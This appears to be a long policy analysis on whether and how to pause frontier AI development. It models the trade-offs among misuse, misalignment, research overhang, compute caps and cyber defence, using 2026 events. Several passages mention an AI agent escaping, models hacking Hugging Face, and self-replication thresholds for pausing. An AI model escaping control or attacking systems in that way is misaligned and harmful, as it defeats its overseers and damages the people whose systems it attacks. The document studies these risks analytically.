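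The events of 2026 support part of her argument. OpenAI found the message board only after the hack, which fits her claim that developers can't tell how dangerous their models are. But OpenAI announced its September halt five days after an agent escaped, so a single company can stop quickly. Stopping a whole industry across several countries would probably take much longer.

One reply to Grace is that governments can set up most of what a pause requires before they start one, for example by agreeing on how inspectors would verify it. Another, which is on Bostrom's list of ways a pause can backfire, is that a pause before people see any danger could look pointless and make them less willing to pause again. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, after the Hugging Face hack.

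Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, preferred a conditional pause. Under his proposal, regulators would require a developer to stop making a system more capable once it crossed a threshold of risk in standard tests, with some room for error. Development could resume when the developer had good evidence that the danger would not arise. For example, the pause might start when a model could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help.

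Shah's main reason, which resembles Bostrom's, is that researchers would have more powerful models to study during the pause. He also expected broader support, because most people can agree not to build a system that tests show to be very dangerous, and nobody would have to give up something they were already doing. He thought experience with deployed models would help society learn to handle misuse, so on his view continued deployment is partly an advantage, although people would have to suffer some misuse to learn from it.

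Manheim, whose own plan was to begin in 2025, replied that political agreements take years; climate treaties can take a decade or more. When a model failed the test, governments might still have no law or treaty that let them respond. Manheim was willing to make the pause conditional on such a test, as long as preparations began immediately. The remaining disagreement is over how low to set the threshold and who enforces it.

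Bostrom's work gives Shah some support. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan becomes a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. In his first scenario, the average wait rises from 3.9 years to about 5, and the risk at launch falls from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In the second, where safety work progresses faster in the later years, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. The risk at launch rises slightly, but the overall outcome is better because developers wait less when the system seems safe.

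OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August was much like a conditional pause, since it followed a finding that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. But Astra already existed by then, and the same will be true of any model that fails a test. The threshold for pausing therefore has to be low enough that a model that crosses it is still safe to keep, and perhaps to use.

### The price of starting later

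If a pause starts later, the models already in use when it begins are more capable. In the earlier example, misuse at existing capability caused 10 units of harm a year, and developers launched a new model every half-year, each adding 1.2 units a year. Suppose the most dangerous launch is still more than two years away, so the same two-year pause could begin now or in two years. By the later date, developers will have launched four more models, and misuse at existing capability will cause 14.8 units of harm a year.

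Suppose also that researchers learn more from those better models, so the later pause lowers expected misalignment harm from 30 units to 12, rather than to 18.

| | Pause starts now | Pause starts in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse at existing capability during the pause | 20 | 29.6 |
| Successor misuse prevented | 6 | 6 |
| Misalignment harm prevented | 12 | 18 |
| Misalignment harm remaining | 18 | 12 |
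| **Total harm remaining** | **38** | **41.6** |
| **Benefit** | **18** | **24** |

The later pause looks worse to people living through it because misuse makes up 71 per cent of the remaining harm, compared with 53 per cent if the pause starts now. Yet its benefit is a third larger, because the extra 9.6 units of misuse would have happened over those two years even without a pause. People are therefore likely to criticise continued deployment most when a pause is late, which may also be when the pause is most useful.

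The advantage disappears if the pause comes too late. If there is a one-in-three chance that developers make the dangerous launch during the two-year wait, the expected gain on misalignment falls from 18 units to 12, and starting now is just as good. If the chance is higher, starting now is better. Much of the disagreement between Grace and Bostrom comes down to this probability and how much more researchers would learn by waiting.

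If a pause started later, the next models would also be more dangerous. Developers who broke an early pause, or ended it too soon, would be training a model one step beyond today's. If the pause instead started after two more years and four more launches, the same lapse would produce a model five steps beyond today's, and any fault it shared with the models that hacked Hugging Face could do far more damage.

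## Can existing models bring about more capable successors during a pause?

A two-year pause gives safety researchers two more years only if dangerous successors arrive two years later than they otherwise would. A company that stops training can still use its staff, chips and best existing model to work on the next one. Internal deployment could therefore shrink the main benefit of a pause even if nobody misused a model.

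### Progress without a large training run

Developers already use their models for AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a spectrum of such uses. At one end, models write code to filter training data and speed up the mathematical operations on companies' chips, as they have for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor alone, and the successor would build the next, without any person understanding how. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Even modest help matters during a pause, because any better training method researchers find will make the next model more capable when training resumes.

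Post-training can also raise capability without a new pre-training run. The research group Epoch AI points out that training a model to reason often improves it more than other kinds of post-training that use the same amount of computing. A strict training-only pause would forbid post-training on frontier models, but Anthropic's current delay does not. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. That AI could then help build smarter ones.

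A third way is to use more computing power when running the model. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can check the answers. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one correct answer. According to Epoch AI, tools such as web search and coding environments also strongly affect what a model can do. A model might therefore be able to do considerably more at the end of a pause than at the start, even if nobody has changed its weights.

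Finally, developers can train one model on the outputs of another. This is called distillation, and it mostly helps companies that are behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether Chinese companies and developers of open models can use it to make up for having far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. During a pause, companies that are behind could distil the existing frontier models and narrow the gap, but they would then have no better models to copy. For this reason the AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow Chinese developers too.

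### What a six-week delay delays

On December 1 Lifland published an estimate, based on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days if other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

How can six weeks shrink to less than three days? The forecasting model is complicated, but a much simpler calculation shows the logic. Suppose capability depends on how much research a company has done, and a new model makes research go $s$ times as fast as before. If the company gets that model $W$ days late, it does $W$ days of research at the old speed, and the time it loses is

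$$\text{days lost} = W\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If the new model would have sped up research by 6 per cent, getting it 42 days late delays research by about 2.4 days. The later training run also benefits from whatever researchers discovered in the meantime. At the other extreme, if the company could do no useful research until the new model was ready, it would lose all 42 days.

The same logic applies to waiting periods, which let a company train a new model but not use it immediately for research on its successors. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially.

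Lifland estimates how long these waits would delay two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which would match the best humans at AI research and fully automate it. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which would be able to automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

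| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Some of these delays are longer than the wait itself because the company waits again after each new model. Häggström supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude once it is rapidly improving itself. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, but the total delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock note is only slightly behind. If each new model made research one and a half times as fast as the previous model did, each wait would delay research by 4.7 days, and six would delay it by 28. The delay grows as AI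 takes over more of the research, because each new model then speeds up research more, so repeated 14-day waits could delay dangerous AI for longer than a single six-week delay to pre-training.

All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock used the same forecasting model, so their results do not independently confirm his. The figures for 60 to 90 days also assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might avoid most of the waiting.

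Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September. On these figures they are right, because the longest delay in the table is about five months.

### How much of a long pause would be lost?

Under a training-only pause, researchers could keep finding better methods but could not build any frontier model with them until the pause ended. Anthropic postponed a single pre-training run, so its experience does not show that a two-year pause would delay dangerous AI by only a month or two.

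Unused discoveries create what AI researchers call an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the term for how much more capable leading labs could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. When a pause ends, developers can apply these discoveries all at once, and progress may partly catch up.

Let $T$ be the length of the pause and $f$ the fraction of normal progress that research makes while it lasts. If the dangerous launch would otherwise have come at the end of the pause or later, then

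$$\text{delay} = T(1 - f)$$

Lifland estimates that $f$ is about 94 per cent for the six-week delay. The earlier example of a two-year pause, which used invented figures, in effect assumed that $f$ was zero. Now suppose that safety work still lowers the danger by 2.1 per cent a month, and that without the pause the dangerous launch would have come at the end of the second year.

| Progress that continues during the pause ($f$) | Delay to the dangerous launch | Misalignment harm prevented | Benefit of the pause |
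|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 months | 12 | 18 |
| 50% | 12 months | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| 75% | 6 months | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 94% | 1.4 months | 0.9 | 6.9 |

Research during the pause could therefore remove most of the benefit without anyone committing an extra crime. The 6 units from preventing misuse of successors remain in every row, because developers cannot train successors until the two years are over.

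For a two-year pause, $f$ would probably be well below 94 per cent. Researchers would have to test ideas on small models, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. But AI could also get better at research as people found new ways to use it. $f$ could even exceed 100 per cent if a shortage of chips had been holding back experiments and a company moved chips to them from its cancelled training runs. In that case the pause could bring the dangerous launch forward.

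A late pause is partly protected against this. If developers would otherwise have launched the dangerous model six months after the pause began, a two-year ban on training it delays the launch by at least 18 months, however much research continues. The pause loses time only if developers were further from the dangerous model than people thought, or if post-training, extra computing power or tools make existing models dangerous enough.

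A pause can still be useful even if it creates an overhang. Larsen and colleagues argue that a pause does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Governments could also lift the restrictions gradually, so that developers would not apply two years of discoveries all at once.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

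Both figures could be far off. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

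Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips also speed up progress. Tadepalli uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

$L$ is research labour, by people or AI, and $C$ is the computing available for research. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. When Tadepalli counts growth in computing separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

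If we take METR's figure of 1.9 at face value, banning AI from capability research would reduce the current rate of progress by between a quarter and two-fifths. Progress would fall to about 1.45 times the old rate if AI accounts for half of the increase, and to about 1.2 times if it accounts for 80 per cent. Most of the progress would continue, because people would still be doing research with a great many chips. Continued use of existing models is therefore only part of the reason the delay from a pause might be lost, though a growing part if AI keeps improving at research.

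Some people at METR think the acceleration has already reached a dangerous level. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR, believes Anthropic has crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which Cotra did not take part, is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

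In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. Models were automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. On November 29, however, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

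These statements may be compatible. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives scientists in designing, training and debugging its successors. Such help could be a major factor in progress without making progress faster overall, for instance if each further improvement is becoming harder to find. An AI that writes code in minutes also saves little time if researchers then wait a week for chips to test it. The October report is stronger evidence about speed because it assessed speed directly, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figure in the passages the newspaper reported. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

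The evidence from Google and Anthropic suggests that continued internal use of AI during a pause would shorten the delay more at some companies than at others. At a lab where AI does little to speed up the whole process, the effect would be small. At Anthropic it would probably be much larger.

### Limiting the computing for research

Since people can also advance capability without AI's help, some proposals limit the chips available for research instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing used to make models more capable, including training, experiments and any internal use of AI for that purpose. Their example company uses 64 per cent of its computing this way and 19 per cent to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion",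 in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

Greenblatt's formula helps explain why a cap could have such a large effect. If the example company cut research from 64 per cent to 15 per cent of its computing and research labour stayed the same, software progress would slow to about half its former speed. If AI did all the research and its labour fell by the same proportion as research computing, progress would slow to less than a quarter of its former speed.

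In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, compare such caps with two restrictions on internal use. A lag requires a company to do its research with models that are, say, three months old, while a freeze bars it from using any model above a chosen level of capability. They judge caps to be about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and think a combination would be best. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag has more effect later, as the difference between a new model and a three-month-old one grows. They say they may well change their minds, and that if one policy proves much easier to get adopted, people should support it.

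Other researchers disagree about how much progress depends on computing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing went into each. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the computing required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett doubts that limits on computing alone would slow innovation much.

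*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports caps more strongly. It forecasts that if computing grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete will also grow half as fast. But this result follows from assuming that better algorithms require more computing for experiments. That assumption rules out AI continuing to improve itself through better software on the same chips, which many supporters of a pause fear most. Barnett's catalogue has a different weakness, since people developed the innovations it lists before AI could do much of the research. Neither study can show how well a cap would work once AI does most of the research.

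OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting the result of pre-training rather than its inputs. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is usually better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Post-training could also continue under the limit, and an overhang would build up unless the limit covered research on algorithms too.

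### Why customers matter less than researchers

Most public use of existing models doesn't help develop more capable successors. Using a chatbot to write emails, even fraudulent ones by the hundred thousand, doesn't improve the next model, and the chips handling those requests can't be used for research at the same time. In one illustration of Larsen and Dean's proposal, the company cuts back on capability research and uses the freed chips to serve customers, which raises the share of its computing spent on them from 19 to 51 per cent.

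An economic model of an AI lab leads to a similar conclusion. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers where a lab should find more computing for safety research. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. Taking it from customers can still make AI safer, because the extra research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in Gan's main scenario. But a company that gave the customers' chips to its capability researchers instead would probably speed up the arrival of successors.

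Public and internal use partly overlap. Companies can train new models on customer conversations, which Larsen and Dean count as capability research. Some customers are AI developers, who can distil a public model or use it for their own research. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, so if it released a new model during those two weeks, a competitor could use the model for research before Anthropic did. elifland and romeo distinguish an internal lag from a uniform one, which would also apply to outside users. A pause could also let customers keep access to frontier models but forbid them to use the models for capability research, though companies would find this hard to enforce.

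Banning all internal use would be simpler, but it would take the models away from safety researchers, whose work is the purpose of the pause. If regulators allowed safety research, they would have to separate it from capability research, and much research is both. Larsen and Dean would count as capability research any work that improves capability, even if it also improves safety. Under a strict cap, this could discourage some useful safety research. A looser rule would let companies relabel capability research as safety work.

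To keep most of its delay, a pause therefore has to restrict capability research as well as training. It could cap research computing, or impose a long lag or a freeze on using the best models for such research. It would also have to count post-training that extends a frontier model's capabilities as training. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any such restriction requires companies to report how they use their computing and outside auditors to check the reports. Even a simple rule against using a new model for research would fail if the company could run that model on unmonitored chips.

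OpenAI's September halt came closer to this than Anthropic's current delay, because OpenAI also stopped running its newest models with tools. That must have interrupted much of their use in research, whereas Anthropic's researchers can keep using the company's existing models throughout its delay.

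## Could a pause make misuse worse than it would otherwise have been?

Even if companies stopped capability research as well as training, a pause could still make misuse worse than it would have been without one, as in the stronger claim.

The best argument that a pause could make misuse worse is that it would delay more capable models, which could also protect people. Bostrom includes this argument in a list of fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He writes that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to "dangers from applications of already developed levels of AI", which more advanced AI could have helped to reduce.

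Several other items on his list could increase misuse. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might steer AI towards destructive uses. A recession might lead people to see the world as a fight over limited resources. The world would also miss the chance to get used to weaker AI before stronger AI arrives. Most of the remaining items are political, such as a temporary pause that becomes permanent or an enforcement system that turns totalitarian. Bostrom considers the possibilities "many and quite plausible", but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

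### Waiting in a dangerous world

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison faces two kinds of risk. Waiting for the operation is a state risk, because every day brings a small chance of a fatal heart attack and these chances add up. The operation is more dangerous than any single day of waiting, but it is a transition risk, which the patient faces only once. Misuse of existing models is a state risk, while the launch of a much more capable AI is a transition risk.

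Gan points out that a pause temporarily removes the transition risk, which Gan calls "step hazard", while the state risk continues. Going more slowly does not reduce the transition risk either, because in Gan's model it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Safety research does reduce it. If nobody makes AI safer during a pause, people are exposed to misuse of existing models for longer and then face the same dangerous launch.

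Bostrom asks what would happen if the yearly death rate, 1 in 40 in his main model, changed at about the time AGI became possible. The rate could rise if specialised AI systems spread the ability to make biological weapons, made huge swarms of drones possible or helped to start a major war. It could fall if AI led to medical breakthroughs, although clinical trials and worldwide distribution take years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, and counts this as a reason to keep waits short.

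When Bostrom doubles the annual death rate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20, the best pause gets shorter, but he describes the effect as "fairly modest". That increase would mean about 200 million more deaths a year, and nobody has linked existing models to harm on anything like that scale. In his framework, then, fraud and cyberattacks at their present level would hardly affect how long to wait. This is partly because he already counts deaths from disease and ageing against waiting, and misuse adds little to so large a number. Someone who doubts that AI would prevent those deaths should give misuse more weight relative to them, but would also see much less reason to hurry overall.

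Bostrom also considers a case where the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400, the rate he expects after a successful launch. The best pause then gets longer, but not dramatically if people discount future benefits by 3 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, it can become much longer when the initial risk from AI is high. In another example, people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years at today's death rate.

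The pause doesn't change the death rate in any of these scenarios, only how long the new rate lasts. That can still make the stronger claim true if launching the successor would have ended the danger sooner.

### The defences that successors would bring

Project Glasswing offers some of the best evidence on whether a new model can protect people. Through it, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the flaws these firms disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models.

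Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and fixed flaws as quickly as before. Some of the protection may have spread to other companies. Independent researchers, who hunt for flaws for rewards, lacked access to Mythos Preview and now had to compete with it. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

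The evidence on attacks is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, mainly because attackers were already exploiting a smaller share of the flaws when the firms disclosed them. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm's disclosures rose from 1,000 flaws to 2,500, for example, and attackers exploited 14 each time, the share would drop from 1.4 to about 0.6 per cent.

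Mosk's results are therefore good evidence that defenders found many more flaws without helping attackers, but not that misuse fell. Misuse may fall later because the firms have fixed flaws that attackers could otherwise have discovered. That depends on customers installing the fixes, and Mosk could not observe whether they did.

Defenders would have missed these gains if a pause had begun before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, but the pause would also have kept a model of that ability away from attackers for longer. A pause that began now would leave Mythos Preview in use, and defenders still have plenty to do with it. According to Anthropic figures that Mosk cites, the firms found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. In June, Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations, still a tiny fraction of those that need protection.

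A pause would therefore deprive defenders only of what the next model would add to what they can already do with present ones, though that could be a lot. In a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 at attacking software flaws in controlled environments. The strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time scored 38.1 and 40.7. Defenders need much the same skill to find flaws before attackers do.

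The Glasswing firms also benefited from having the model when attackers did not. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses such head starts mathematically. They work only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere and before the developer releases the withheld one to the public. Withholding a model can also delay other defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers need an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, for example by stealing or copying a model, while ordinary defenders need 1.43 years. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements.

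Commey's paper is about whether to release the weights of an existing model. A training pause is different because attackers cannot steal a model that nobody has trained. The same imbalance could arise during a pause only if developers withheld models they had already finished, or if some developers kept training.

### How open models change the balance

Open models are especially important here because users can remove their safeguards. A criminal may get more help from an open model than from a more capable closed one that refuses harmful requests and whose developer monitors for misuse.

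Open models are only months behind the best closed models at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

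In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months, using a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so this does not mean the gap has widened again. Epoch AI found in May that open models had been an average of four months behind in general ability since January. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April.

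Open models would probably have reached today's closed frontier in roughly half a year anyway, so a pause does not cause that increase in danger. But it does change which models defenders have when open models get there. Suppose defenders use the best closed model, attackers use the best open one, open models trail by six months, and the pause also stops open models once they reach the frontier. The table gives each capability level as the month in which closed models would have reached it without a pause, with the start of the pause as month 0.

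| Months since the pause began | Defenders without a pause | Attackers without a pause | Defenders with a pause | Attackers with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 24 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The stronger claim is most plausible for the first six months, when the pause denies defenders better models but doesn't yet hold attackers back, because they are still catching up. After that, it holds both sides back. By the end of two years, attackers' models are 18 months behind where they would have been, but defenders have lost their six-month lead.

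For a large software company, the lead may be worth more than a standstill, because the company can use a better model immediately to find flaws before attackers do. A hospital with old computers and a small technical staff can't do much with a six-month lead. It may need two years to protect itself against today's attacks, and without a pause it would face several new generations of them in that time. A standstill would therefore help slow defenders most, provided they used the time to protect themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, making the similar point that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

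The table may also overstate how fast attackers would catch up, because developers of open models would have no new closed models to distil.

### If less careful developers keep going

The balance would be worse for defenders if the pause did not stop everyone. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If only the leading country paused for two years, the most capable models could therefore come from another country during the second year.

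These models might be easier to misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 may be harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

The rival would probably have built most of its models anyway, so a pause elsewhere causes only the misuse of them that results from customers, researchers and investors moving to the rival and helping it advance faster or reach more people. The pause also leaves defenders without the closed models that would have kept them ahead of attackers. Defenders could use the rival's models, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models in July, but they would have no advantage over attackers using the same ones.

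The campaign group PauseAI, which wants an international treaty, accepts that national pauses might fail. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes sanctions against countries that do not comply, and tracking AI chip sales to detect secret projects. PauseAI says that careless companies catching up would be "a fair concern" if the pause ended on a fixed date, but it wants the pause to last until developers can prove that AI is safe. That answers the worry about what careless companies might build afterwards, but it doesn't prevent them from releasing models up to the permitted level with weak safeguards during the pause.

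The problem is much smaller for short pauses. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. OpenAI's halt in September lasted no more than eleven days, which is far too short for a rival to close a gap of several months.

### More computing and more practice

A company that stops training could use the freed chips to serve more people. In Gan's main scenario, a lab devotes 50 per cent of its computing to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Gan considers two kinds of pause. In one, customers get all the computing, which more than doubles their share. In the other, safety research gets the chips from capability research, which gives it eleven times as much computing, and customers keep the same share.

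If all the chips went to serving customers, customers would probably use the extra capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply. In September, while some of its training runs were on hold, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of capacity. Cheaper plans and the interface for software developers stayed open (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

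This could directly cause more misuse during a pause. If misuse grew in proportion to the computing available to customers, it would more than double, enough to erase the benefit in the two-year example. But most criminals probably aren't held back by a shortage of computing. Writing fraudulent emails takes very little, and even AISI's long attack simulations cost only about $85 a run with the closed models it compared. Fraudsters also need to find victims and get their money, and extra chips do little to help with either. A company could also give the spare capacity to defenders. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing.

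Attackers, like developers, can get more out of the same model with better tools or more computing. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of research on hacking ability, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. With a larger computing budget, the task length rose to 10.5 hours. The summary also reports that this length has been doubling every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the larger budget gave about the same gain as ten months of new models.

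Misuse of existing models could therefore grow a good deal during a pause. But attackers would learn most of the same techniques without a pause, and could apply them to better models as well. A pause does give attackers more time to study the weaknesses of a few models that do not become obsolete. Developers could use the same time to improve the safeguards on those models while the models' capabilities stayed fixed.

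Society would keep learning from existing models too, so Bostrom's concern about lost experience applies mainly to their successors. If several years of improvements arrived together when the pause ended, people would have less time to adapt to each. Project Glasswing gives some reason for optimism, because software firms took no longer to fix flaws even when the number being found suddenly surged. But these firms were among the best-resourced in the world, and they had the new model before the public did.

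### How long is it worth waiting?

The argument about lost defences can be turned into a rule for when to stop waiting. Let $h$ be the yearly chance of a disaster through misuse with existing models, and $k$ the yearly chance once a successor arrives. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that launching the successor after $t$ years ends in disaster. To keep the comparison simple, assume that all these disasters are equally bad. The probability of getting through a period of $H$ years without one is

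$$S(t) = e^{-ht} \times (1 - p(t)) \times e^{-k(H-t)}$$

The three factors are the chances of surviving the wait, the launch and the remaining years. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to $t$ shows that waiting longer improves the odds as long as

$$\frac{-p'(t)}{1 - p(t)} > h - k$$

The left side is the proportional rate at which safety work is improving the chance of a successful launch, and the right side is the extra misuse risk from not having the successor. Neither side depends on $H$, the length of the whole period.

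Suppose $p$ starts at 10 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent each full year. Suppose $h$ is 1 per cent and $k$ is 0.4 per cent, so successors would prevent more than half of the misuse risk.

| Years waited | Risk of disaster at launch | Yearly gain from safety work | Yearly cost in extra misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.22% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 1.44% | 0.6% |
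| 4 | 4.5% | 0.94% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 0.62% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 2.0% | 0.41% | 0.6% |

Waiting is worthwhile for about 6.2 years. Someone who counted all of $h$ as harm from waiting, rather than only the part that successors would prevent, would stop waiting after about 3.7 years, when the launch would still be more than one and a half times as dangerous as at 6.2 years.

Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder from 2021, in which it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. That is the rule above with $k$ set to zero, which assumes that a successful launch ends all the background danger. This assumption might be reasonable for a superintelligence that could protect humanity from almost anything, but it is much less reasonable for the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic, which people would also misuse. In his own model, Bostrom subtracts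 the death rate that would remain after a successful launch, just as the rule here subtracts $k$.

If successors would make misuse worse, $k$ is greater than $h$ and the right side is negative. Misuse is then a reason to wait longer, even if safety work has stopped making progress. Following the rule literally would then mean never launching, because the rule leaves out any other benefits a successor might have.

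The rule can also account for misuse that the pause itself causes if we add it to $h$. If spare computing power or other effects of the pause raised $h$ from 1 to 1.5 per cent, while $k$ stayed at 0.4 per cent, the best wait would fall substantially, from 6.2 to about 3.3 years, but would still be longer than a two-year pause.

### When the stronger claim holds

The stronger claim is true whenever $h$, including anything the pause adds to it, is greater than $k$. But the pause stops being worthwhile only when $h - k$ exceeds the gain from safety work. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the existing models are. In the next table, successors always prevent 60 per cent of misuse risk, and the risk at launch falls as before.

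| Yearly misuse risk now ($h$) | With a successor ($k$) | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 14.1 years |
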